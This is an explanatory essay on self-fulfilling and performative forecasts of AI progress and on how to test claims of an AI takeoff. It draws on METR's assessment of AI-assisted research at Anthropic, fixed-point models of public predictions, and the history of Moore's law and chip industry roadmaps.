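# Self-fulfilling expectations about AI progress and how to test claims of a takeoff

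## What a takeoff claim says and what a self-fulfilling belief is

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems are doing much of the work of improving AI. A self-fulfilling belief comes true because people hold it and act on it. Both ideas apply to the recent history of AI. Companies, investors and forecasters expect fast progress, spend money on computers and researchers because of that expectation, and then see fast progress, so it is hard to say what the progress has confirmed.

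The events of 2026 show how hard it is to tell an accurate forecast from a self-fulfilling one. In May, Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that by the end of 2028 there would more likely than not be an AI system that could build a better version of itself on request, with no human help (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In June, Anthropic published an essay, co-written by Clark, on how close such self-improvement might be. The company was then preparing to go public, and Fortune (2026) put its value at almost $1 trillion. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how many people then reconsidered their own forecasts. Clark may simply have understood the technology. It may also be that investors would have paid for less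 if they had expected less, and the models would then have improved more slowly. The order of events fits both explanations, and both could be true.

### Models, compute, benchmarks and agents

A model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a program produced by training and made up of a very large set of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers using data until the program produces useful text, code or images. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, and a developer can get more of it by renting or building more chips.

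Better algorithms also improve models. The research group Epoch AI explains that better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles its training compute and its algorithms get three times as much out of each operation, its effective compute grows sixfold. Investors' money buys chips directly, but it improves algorithms only indirectly, by paying for salaries and experiments. AI systems that help with research can contribute to improving the algorithms.

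A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence to measure, so they test many separate capabilities this way. SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and the model must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, models went from scores in the low single digits to saturation in two years. A benchmark is saturated when models score close to the maximum, and it can then no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. The time horizon leaves more room for improvement to show. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually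 50%.

An agent is a model with access to tools and the freedom to take many steps towards a goal. A chatbot suggests code for a person to try, while an agent can run the code itself, read the error message and try again. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. Agents matter to claims of a takeoff because building AI consists largely of tasks like this one.

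### Four claims that people run together

Someone who announces that AI is taking off may be making any of four claims:

1. Progress is fast.
2. Progress is faster than before.
3. Progress is faster because AI helps to build AI.
4. This acceleration will sustain itself.

Only the claims about AI's own contribution and about self-sustaining acceleration concern a takeoff, because the other two could hold in an industry where people did all the research.

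Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours. This progress is very fast, but the three figures do not show an acceleration, because task length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models from one company are too few to settle a trend. Anthropic bases its claim that progress is accelerating on a broader trend, in which the doubling time of task length fell from about seven months to about four.

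There is independent evidence that progress sped up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In an analysis with data up to late 2025, it found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, with the change of pace in April 2024. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures. Two straight lines predicted the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for the reasoning models. A match in timing is weak evidence of a cause, but a new training method could plausibly explain the acceleration without AI doing the research.

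The claim about AI's own contribution needs evidence on causes, and the most direct attempt to gather it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team reviewed internal data on performance, training compute and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

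The doubling is uncertain. The new pace is anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Whether AI caused the doubling is even harder for outsiders to judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's safety policy separates the speed of progress from its cause. It sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) lays out the two conditions for meeting it. First, progress must be running, or the company must expect it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible to attribute the speed-up to AI's part in the research rather than to growth in compute or other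 inputs. A company that doubled its pace by buying chips would meet only the first condition. This is input-driven acceleration, which is faster progress that more money, chips, data or staff can explain. AI feedback is the share of progress that comes from AI systems helping to build better ones.

Even strong AI feedback may not sustain itself, since AI might double the pace of research once and then speed it up no further. Ord deliberately defines recursive self-improvement broadly, as any process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, whether capability explodes, progress merely speeds up by some multiple, or the gains soon fizzle out. Cotra adds that a doubled pace is hard to maintain, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. The help from AI therefore has to keep increasing just to maintain the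 new speed. Self-sustaining acceleration requires more than that, because each gain in AI software must make the next one arrive sooner without faster growth in chips or staff.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is weaker than evidence that acceleration will cause further acceleration. Anthropic is also careful on this point. Its essay describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, efficiency gains compound while people still choose the research directions, or AI systems build their successors alone. The company thinks the first is unlikely and the second is the most likely. It also reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck in its own work.

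### Takeoff and takeoff speed

Good (1965) set out the argument behind the idea of a takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

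Good thought that conclusion was beyond question. But it depends on each improvement making the next one possible quickly enough, and he gave no reason why it must. His argument also starts with a machine that already outperforms people at everything, whereas the evidence from 2026 is about systems that do part of the work under human direction.

Takeoff speed is usually defined as the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence far exceeds the most capable people at nearly all of them. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, objects that both terms are loosely defined. People who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a mild version of it. This sets the start of takeoff earlier, so they seem to expect a longer takeoff than they really do.

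Cotra proposes measuring the pace of physical technology instead. The baseline is the average rate at which scientists and engineers have made discoveries and improvements over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra then supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would bring.

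Believers in a fast takeoff expect AI that fully automates AI research to become vastly superhuman within months, and soon afterwards to produce technologies that people would have needed hundreds of years to develop. Believers in a slow takeoff also expect a feedback loop, but they think it has to include the automation of physical work, such as making chips, so they expect the transformation to take years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will make research modestly faster or only keep it from slowing down.

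The proposal makes it much clearer what the two sides disagree about, but it is less useful as an early test. On the fast view, physical technology barely changes while software is improving explosively, so an ordinary year for batteries and robots would count against a slow takeoff already under way but would be little evidence for or against a fast one. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, makes a related distinction between the direction of AI progress and the speed and scale of the change. One can accept that AI will do more and more of the work of building AI and still doubt that this will transform the world within a few years.

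### Self-fulfilling prophecies and focal points

Belief in a fast takeoff is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety specialists, according to the host's introduction to Naam's sceptical guest essay, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). Sociologists have long studied what happens when many people share a belief about their own future. Their starting point is the Thomas theorem of 1928: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences."

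Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated the theorem with a parable about the imaginary Last National Bank, which is sound in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors line up to withdraw their savings, the lines frighten other depositors, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He noted that a self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to expose afterwards, because the prophet can point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right from the start. He also mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true.

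Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the outset, which is awkward when the facts were not yet settled, as with the future of a technology. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) replaces this condition with a counterfactual: if people had believed something different, something different would have happened. It also requires that the outcome really occur, because merely thinking the prediction came true is confirmation bias. Finally, at least some of those involved must mistake the causal order, believing that their belief merely reflected the facts.

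Sceptics of an AI takeoff sometimes treat two different cases as one. Enthusiasts may be mistaking an ordinary trend for a takeoff, in which case their prediction has not come true. Or progress may really have sped up because the prediction attracted money.

A shared belief can also be self-fulfilling without anyone being mistaken. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate. Many of his students picked the clock at Grand Central Station, at noon. The American Economic Association gives this as the standard example of a focal point, a solution that stands out as the natural one without anyone arranging it. The choice reflected the students' habits more than the station's merits. In a 2005 interview, Steelman's *Thomas Schelling*, Schelling explained that students at the men's and women's colleges of 1950s New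 England took the train to New York for dates, and all the trains went to Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer.

A forecast can become a focal expectation, a belief that people act on because they expect others to act on it too. If a chipmaker, a power company and an AI developer each expect the others to prepare for rapid progress, each has a reason to prepare as well. All of them may know that the plan works only because the others share it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) applies the Thomas theorem and the example of a bank run to AI, and argues that the mere expectation of a technological threshold could disrupt society before anyone reaches it. The argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how large such effects are.

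### Real progress from a self-fulfilling belief

The depositors' belief caused the bank's collapse, but the bank really was bankrupt. Similarly, a model's abilities are real even if over-optimistic investors funded its training. Progress that a self-fulfilling belief helped cause can therefore be real, but it isn't evidence that the belief was right about the technology.

Neither finding shows whether a takeoff has begun. If optimism attracts money, the money buys chips, and the chips account for all the extra progress, then the forecast of rapid progress was self-fulfilling but there has been no takeoff. If the money instead pays for systems good enough to speed up AI research, and progress keeps accelerating after spending levels off, then there is a takeoff, even though optimism may have started it.

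The two questions need different comparisons. Testing whether AI feedback is driving progress means holding chips, staff and money fixed, or adjusting for them, and seeing how much acceleration is left. The test for belief is to estimate what would have happened if people had expected something else. Biggs describes how medical researchers do this with painkillers. They give the drug to one group of patients openly and to another through a drip without the patients' knowledge, and the difference in pain relief measures the effect of the belief. Researchers can't run the same experiment on the AI industry, because companies know when they are being funded. The evidence has to come from cases in which expectations shifted for reasons unrelated to the technology.

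## How a forecast can change the outcome it predicts

Economists worried about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before anyone tried to forecast AI. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, who later cofounded game theory, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that people act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, which changes the economy so that the forecast no longer fits it. He thought this problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about nature. He also saw that the size of the effect depends on who is forecasting, because a forecaster with a monopoly changes the outcome more than one of several competitors does.

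*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in AI. Optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones may slow it by reducing investment. The paper does not estimate the size of the effect, which is hard to do.

### The fixed-point reply

Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Herbert Simon studied election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices. They distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret and which therefore cannot affect the outcome, from public ones, which people can act on. They asked when a public prediction could still come true.

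A forecast can be right even if publishing it changes the outcome. If a forecaster publishes a prediction p between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, the outcome that follows can be written as R(p). The prediction is right if p = R(p), and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. On a graph of R, with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because the outcome cannot be less than 0, and ends on or below it because the outcome cannot be more than 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecaster who publishes the prediction at that point will be right.

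The proof shows that an accurate forecast exists, but not how to find it. The result also doesn't always extend to forecasts that give probabilities. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in a well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### A forecast that amplifies progress

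A simple model shows how this could work in AI. Let g be a year's progress in powers of ten of effective compute, so that g = 1 means a tenfold increase. Let e be the progress that investors, companies and researchers expected for that year, and suppose that

g = a + b·e

Here a is the progress that would happen if nobody expected any, and b measures how much expected progress adds to actual progress by drawing in money, chips and people. This example uses a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, which are illustrative values, not estimates.

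If everyone expects progress of 0.4, because the technology would deliver that much if expectations had no effect, actual progress is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the forecast was too low. If forecasters then raise it to 0.6, progress is 0.7, and if they raise it to 0.7, progress is 0.75. Forecasts that start too high fall in the same way. An expectation of 1.2 produces progress of 1.0, and an expectation of 1.0 produces 0.9. Each revision halves the remaining error. The only forecast that comes true is a/(1 − b) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

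At that point, expectations account for half of the progress. Effective compute grows about sixfold in the year, but would have grown only 2.5-fold if nobody had expected any progress. The share depends on what people would otherwise have expected. If they would have expected 0.4 orders of magnitude, progress would have been 0.6, and the higher expectation accounts for only a quarter of the 0.8.

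This is a self-amplifying forecast because it pushes the outcome further in the direction it predicts, though some of the change would have come anyway. It can't make every prediction come true. People who expect 1.2 get faster progress than cautious people would, but still less than 1.2. Expectations also amplify the effect of real discoveries. If a better algorithm raises a by 0.1, progress eventually rises by 0.2, because people see the improvement and invest more. This amplification grows as b approaches 1. With b = 0.8, the self-consistent forecast would be 2.0. With b = 1, progress would exceed every forecast, so people would keep raising their forecasts until the industry ran out of money, chips or power.

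Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that, to publish an accurate forecast, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose that the AI industry gives half weight to a published forecast and half to its own prior expectation of 0.4. The accurate forecast is then about 0.67 instead of 0.8, even though the technology is the same. Palacio-Vera calls these information requirements stringent and notes that forecasters may never learn the correct prediction even if it exists.

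### Two beliefs that both come true

In the linear model, only one belief about progress turns out to be correct, but two can if progress responds differently to expectations. Suppose that investors fund AI only if they expect progress of at least 0.6, and that progress is 0.8 with funding and 0.3 without it. If they expect 0.8, they fund AI and progress is 0.8, while if they expect 0.3, they don't fund it and progress is 0.3. Either expectation would be correct. Each is a self-fulfilling forecast in the strict sense, because it comes true as a result of being believed and a different shared belief would also have come true.

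With many investors, this becomes a coordination game. Chipmakers, power companies and AI developers depend on one another, so each investor does best by matching what the others do. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and gives depositors in a bank run as an example. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid the road they expect others to take.

An engineer who understood every algorithm and chip, but not what investors believed, could not predict whether this industry would reach 0.8 or 0.3. A public forecast can determine which it reaches. If a well-known forecaster announces 0.8, each investor only has to expect that the others have read the announcement and will act on it, even if none of them thinks the forecaster has special insight. The forecast then becomes a focal expectation, and an announcement of 0.3 could have worked the same way.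 Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not. In that case, the forecaster needs credibility most. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law, the chip industry's expectation of steady improvement, as an example of a forecast that became a shared plan.

A forecast can change the outcome and still be wrong. Any forecast of at least 0.6 unlocks the money, so a forecast of 1.5 also leads to 0.8. If expectations drift from 0.59 to 0.61, they cross the threshold, and effective compute goes from doubling each year to growing sixfold. On a chart this would look like a sharp bend in the trend, even if AI had done none of the research.

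Real investors have different thresholds, which turns the sudden step into an S-shaped curve. If the curve is gentle enough, it has only one fixed point, as in the linear model, and a small loss of confidence slows progress somewhat. A steep curve still has two stable outcomes with a tipping point between them, and a small loss of confidence near that point could stop the funding. Which shape fits the AI industry is an empirical question.

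### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Believing a forecast can also make it less likely to come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which drivers then fill. In AI, a forecast of very fast progress might alarm a government into restricting AI development. Jedlička criticises several scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe for leaving out such reactions. The scenarios include feedback that makes the danger grow, but none in which people notice what is happening and resist.

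Suppose that regulators step in whenever the leading forecast is 0.7 or more, and that progress is 0.3 if they do and 0.8 if they don't. No forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast below 0.7 leads to progress of 0.8 and any forecast of 0.7 or more leads to 0.3. A forecaster who repeated last year's result would alternate between 0.3 and 0.8 forever and always be wrong. The 1954 argument does not apply here because progress drops suddenly at the threshold, going from above the forecast to below it without ever equalling it.

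Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss an example with the same structure and explain that such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. Schools in Wisconsin, for instance, give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level, and the graduation rate jumps at that level. Farina and Perdomo's remedy is to choose at random among several forecasts. They prove that if a learning method does nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight, a random mixture of its successive models is stable, meaning that no other model would fit the resulting data noticeably better on average. A forecaster facing the regulators would get forecasts that are right on average, though each year's forecast would still miss.

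A simpler solution is to forecast each case separately. "Progress will be 0.8 without regulation and 0.3 with it" is correct whatever the regulators decide. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows why this works: if a forecast affects the outcome only through people's reaction, then fixing the reaction removes the effect. This condition is hard to meet for AI, because a forecast that stated its assumptions about investment could still change the outcome by persuading talented people to become AI researchers. Even so, Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that depend on investment and policy scenarios, mainly because such forecasts are more useful to decision-makers.

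A forecast can be accurate even when the response to it is self-defeating. If caution grows smoothly with expected progress e, so that actual progress is g = 1.2 − 0.5·e, then a forecast of 0.8 is exactly right. Progress would have been 1.2 if nobody had expected any.

Hype can defeat itself more slowly, through disappointment. In the linear model with a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, investors who expect progress of 1.2 get 1.0. If they then lower their expectations gradually, progress settles at 0.8. If they feel deceived and stop expecting any progress, it falls to 0.4, less than a sober forecast would have supported. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes disappointment as the usual end of technological hype, but argues that promises of AGI can postpone it because they refer to a future too distant and vague to check, so attention and investment continue.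 The paper relies on public statements by industry leaders and does not measure how much money those statements brought in. Its argument also applies better to undated promises of AGI than to forecasts of next year's progress, which investors can compare with results.

### Performative prediction in machine learning

Sociologists call a description performative if it helps to change what it describes, so the term covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. Jedlička credits the idea to Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie, who argued that economic theories, indices and models can help to create the conditions they are supposed to explain. For example, traders who rely on a mathematical model of stock prices move those prices when they trade. Performativity is broader than Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, because the description need not be false at first or come true later.

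*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extends machine learning theory, which ordinarily assumes that a model's predictions do not affect the data, to cases where they do. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky will charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The paper separates two ways in which a model can be good. A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

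Their example of a biased coin shows the difference. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 if the forecast is 50%, and every extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. This fixed point has the same form as the one in the linear model of AI progress. But the forecast that minimizes the average squared error is about 83%, which gives a true chance of only 77%. This forecast overstates the chance of heads, but it also raises that chance, which makes the coin easier to predict. The average squared error is 0.188 at the stable forecast and 0.183 at the optimal one.

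A forecaster can reduce error by predicting the outcome better or by influencing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. A comment on the AI Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that steering might explain human overconfidence, since some exaggeration is useful if confidence makes success more likely. The same incentive could affect anyone who publishes probabilities about AI and has enough influence to change the outcomes.

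Companies usually respond to changing data by refitting their models. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a stable point under three conditions. First, the measure of error must curve upwards strongly enough to have one clear minimum. Second, small changes in the data must have only small effects on the slope of that measure. Third, the data must not react too strongly to the model. Each round of refitting then shrinks the distance to the stable point by at least a fixed proportion, just as forecasters in the linear model halved their error every time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails.

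Convergence does not guarantee a good forecast either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the highest error after deployment. As an extreme case, suppose an event happens with exactly the probability a forecaster publishes. A forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, so its results would give the forecaster no reason to change it. But it would predict the event no better than a coin toss, while a forecast of 100% would be right every time.

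### Measuring the effect of belief

Suppose that forecasters expected progress of 0.8 and progress was 0.8. At least three of the linear worlds described above fit this record:

| Effect of belief | a | b | Progress if people expected 0.8 | Progress if people expected none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifies progress | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Has no effect | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slows progress | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

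The forecasters have the same perfect score in all three, so their accuracy is no evidence either way about whether belief affected the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves a much more general version of this point. It is always possible to find forecasts that shape events and still pass a demanding set of statistical tests against the outcomes. The forecaster then looks very good at predicting to anyone who sees only the forecasts and the results.

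More years of data may not separate the effect of expectations from the effect of the facts behind them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies an equation of the same form as g = a + b·e, in which a depends on the facts available to the forecaster. If the forecaster derives e from those facts by a fixed rule, the data cannot in general separate the two effects. When benchmark scores rise, for example, expectations rise with them. Faster progress the next year might come from the technical advance behind the scores or from the money the scores attracted by raising expectations, and there are no two years with the same scores but different expectations to compare.

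The uncertainty matters once expectations change. Suppose progress has been 0.8 while people expected 0.8, and they come to expect 0.4. In the first of the three worlds, where the trend depended on that expectation, progress falls to 0.6, and anyone who extended the old trend is wrong by 0.2. In the second world, the trend continues. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the expected loss from such an extrapolation grows with the square of the effect of beliefs on the outcome and with the square of the change in predictions.

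They also identify three situations in which researchers can separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the facts behind it. The predictions may contain some randomness. They may take only a few values, so that nearly identical cases receive different predictions. Or the prediction rule may be much more complicated than the direct link between facts and outcomes. In all three situations, researchers need a record of the predictions, which is a problem for AI. Forecasters publish their numbers, but most investors do not, and researchers who infer investors' beliefs from their spending are assuming part of what they want to test.

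Random assignment gives the clearest evidence of whether a prediction changes the outcome. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving people predictions at random and testing whether outcomes differ between the groups. By their formula, if an outcome happens 50% of the time after one prediction and 60% after the other, each group needs about 190 cases. If the rates are 50% and 51%, each group needs about 19,000. A bank might have enough customers for a test of that size, but the AI industry as a whole provides only one result a year.

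For AI, an accidental change in expectations would have to replace the experiment. Suppose a widely read forecaster lowers a published forecast after finding an arithmetic mistake, and expected progress falls by 0.2 without any news about AI. If actual progress is then 0.1 lower than it would otherwise have been, b is 0.5. It is hard to estimate what would otherwise have happened, but comparing companies whose backers followed that forecaster with companies whose backers did not might help. The accident must also affect progress only by changing expectations. A rise in interest rates would not qualify, because it makes data centres more expensive to finance whatever anyone thinks about AI.

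## Technology forecasts that steered investment before the AI boom

Before the AI boom, companies and governments spent heavily on the basis of several forecasts about computers. Enough time has passed to compare those forecasts with the results, although none of these cases is a clean experiment. The most successful forecast was Moore's law, the expectation that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year or two.

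### Moore's forecast and its revisions

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, head of research at the Californian chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, explains that Moore's answer came more from economics than from physics. Processing a wafer of silicon costs about the same however many components it holds, so adding components makes each one cheaper. Past some point, though, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore plotted the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component over the previous few years and found that it had doubled annually. He extended the line to 1975, which took the number from about 60 to about 65,000.

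The forecast was accurate. Schaller (1996) reports in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* that a memory chip due out in 1975 had almost 65,000 components. That year Moore, who had since cofounded Intel, lowered the expected rate to a doubling every two years. He expected chips to keep getting larger and their circuits finer, but thought designers had almost run out of empty space to fill. Many writers, including Schaller, give the revised rate as a doubling every 18 months. In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore denied ever having said that.

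Mollick argues that Moore's law looks more accurate than it was because people kept changing what it measured. Moore's 1975 graph included no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he could find none close to the limit of what factories could then make. When his Intel cofounder Robert Noyce reprinted the graph for a wider public in 1977, he omitted the condition that it covered only the most complex chips, and readers saw almost 20 years of unbroken growth. Later writers also applied the name to memory density and processor speed. Mollick's own data on 43 memory chips, from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, show density doubling about every 26 months, but people attached this rate to Moore's law only after it had appeared. This part of the law's success came from relabelling and didn't require belief in the law to change anything in the factories.

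### Did belief keep the trend going?

Moore said in 1996 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the law's pace. Schaller also quotes Carver Mead, the Caltech computer scientist who coined the law's name. Mead said that the law was about human belief, and that Moore had given engineers permission to believe that progress would continue. But Mead had also shown, in calculations published by 1972, that transistors could become much smaller and still work.

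The dates suggest that belief didn't cause the early trend. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think "anybody was planning their business around" his 1975 forecast. If he was right, the forecast can't explain the decade before it, when component counts doubled fastest. But he was recalling events from 30 years earlier and had reason to be modest. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) gives a different account, in which Moore designed the law as a tool to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel needed other companies to develop the materials and machines for each new generation, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry. Engineers could also have expected exponential progress without reading Moore's article, since Schaller reports that the industry generally understood the pace by the mid-1960s.

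Competition could have kept up the pace without any prophecy. Mollick describes the move from 16- to 64-kilobit memory chips around 1980. Most US manufacturers tried advanced techniques that they would need for the following generation, ran into trouble and were late. In earlier years the whole industry would have waited for them. This time Japanese companies improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years ahead of most American rivals and took over the 64-kilobit generation. Costs fell quickly as output grew, so companies that came late, whether because they were slow or because they aimed too far ahead, had to match prices that the leaders could already afford.

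Moore thought his curve had helped the Japanese companies. He told Scientific American that once they saw memory capacity rise fourfold with each generation, they knew for the first time where the industry was heading. In that account, the forecast gave competitors a target, and competition put pressure on them to meet it. It is hard to say how much of the pace the forecast or competition would have produced alone.

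### How a roadmap coordinates suppliers

To make chips with finer circuits, a factory needs new machines to print the patterns, new light-sensitive coatings, purer materials and better inspection equipment, all at about the same time. Separate companies make these things, and they have to start work years before they can sell anything. If one supplier finishes late, it delays everyone else, and those that finished earlier have no customers in the meantime.

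Garcia (1997), in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, describes a technology roadmap as a plan in which an industry agrees on performance targets, the milestones and alternative technologies for reaching them, and a common path for research. If the plan gives a year for circuits of a certain width, a coatings maker can begin work on the assumption that the printing machines will be ready by then. The companies can also see which missing technology threatens the schedule and put more research into it.

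The US chip industry published its first official national roadmap in 1994. Schaller notes that the continuation of Moore's law was one of its central assumptions. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how the roadmap process shortened the time between manufacturing generations. SEMATECH, a consortium of US chipmakers that began with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Pentagon, had set out in 1992 to cut that time from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap was still based on a three-year cycle, but the next generation arrived a year early. The 1997 roadmap then adopted the two-year cycle. An international version soon replaced the national one, with chipmakers from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan taking part.

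After the change, the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell faster, by about 62% a year from 1995 to 1999, compared with about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995. Flamm attributes roughly half of the decline in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half, or 8% to 17% of the total decline, to the shorter cycle. Flamm thinks this estimate is too low because it leaves out the speed that chips gain from smaller components.

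This is better evidence than Moore's remark because the industry deliberately changed its schedule and the pace changed with it. It still does not isolate the roadmap's effect because, as Flamm acknowledges, global competition was intensifying at the same time. Flamm had also helped devise the US policy as a government official.

Later roadmaps kept predicting a return to the three-year cycle, and there were repeated calls to slow down because each new generation cost so much, but companies had kept to two years up to the time of Flamm's paper. A company that slowed down alone risked losing customers to its rivals, and it gained nothing if they all slowed down together. The focal expectation was therefore what each company thought its rivals would do, even when the official forecast was different.

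### Wright's law

A rival explanation of falling costs gives belief a smaller part. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant fraction each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law extends this pattern to the cost of other products. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, write it as

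y = y₀ + ωx

where y is the logarithm of the cost of one unit, x is the logarithm of all the units produced so far, and ω is a negative number that measures how quickly experience lowers the cost. If ω is about −0.32, for example, each doubling of cumulative production makes the product 20% cheaper.

Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, while Moore's law relates progress to time. The two are hard to tell apart. If cumulative production doubles every two years, a product that becomes 20% cheaper with each doubling also becomes 20% cheaper every two years, so both laws fit perfectly. Their predictions differ only when the pace of doubling changes. If the next doubling takes four years, Wright's law predicts a 20% fall in cost over that period, while extending the old trend over time gives a 36% fall.

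Lafond and colleagues tested the two approaches on 51 products and technologies. They fitted each model to a few years of past data, used it to predict later costs and compared the predictions with the actual costs. The models did about equally well, even though Wright's law had the advantage of using actual future production figures. For most of the products, cumulative production had grown so smoothly that the effect of experience was hard to separate from the effect of time. The same problem arises when investors' expectations about AI rise steadily alongside benchmark scores.

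If Wright's law correctly explains chip progress, belief in Moore's law could still have sped it up, but only by persuading companies to build more factories and sell more chips sooner.
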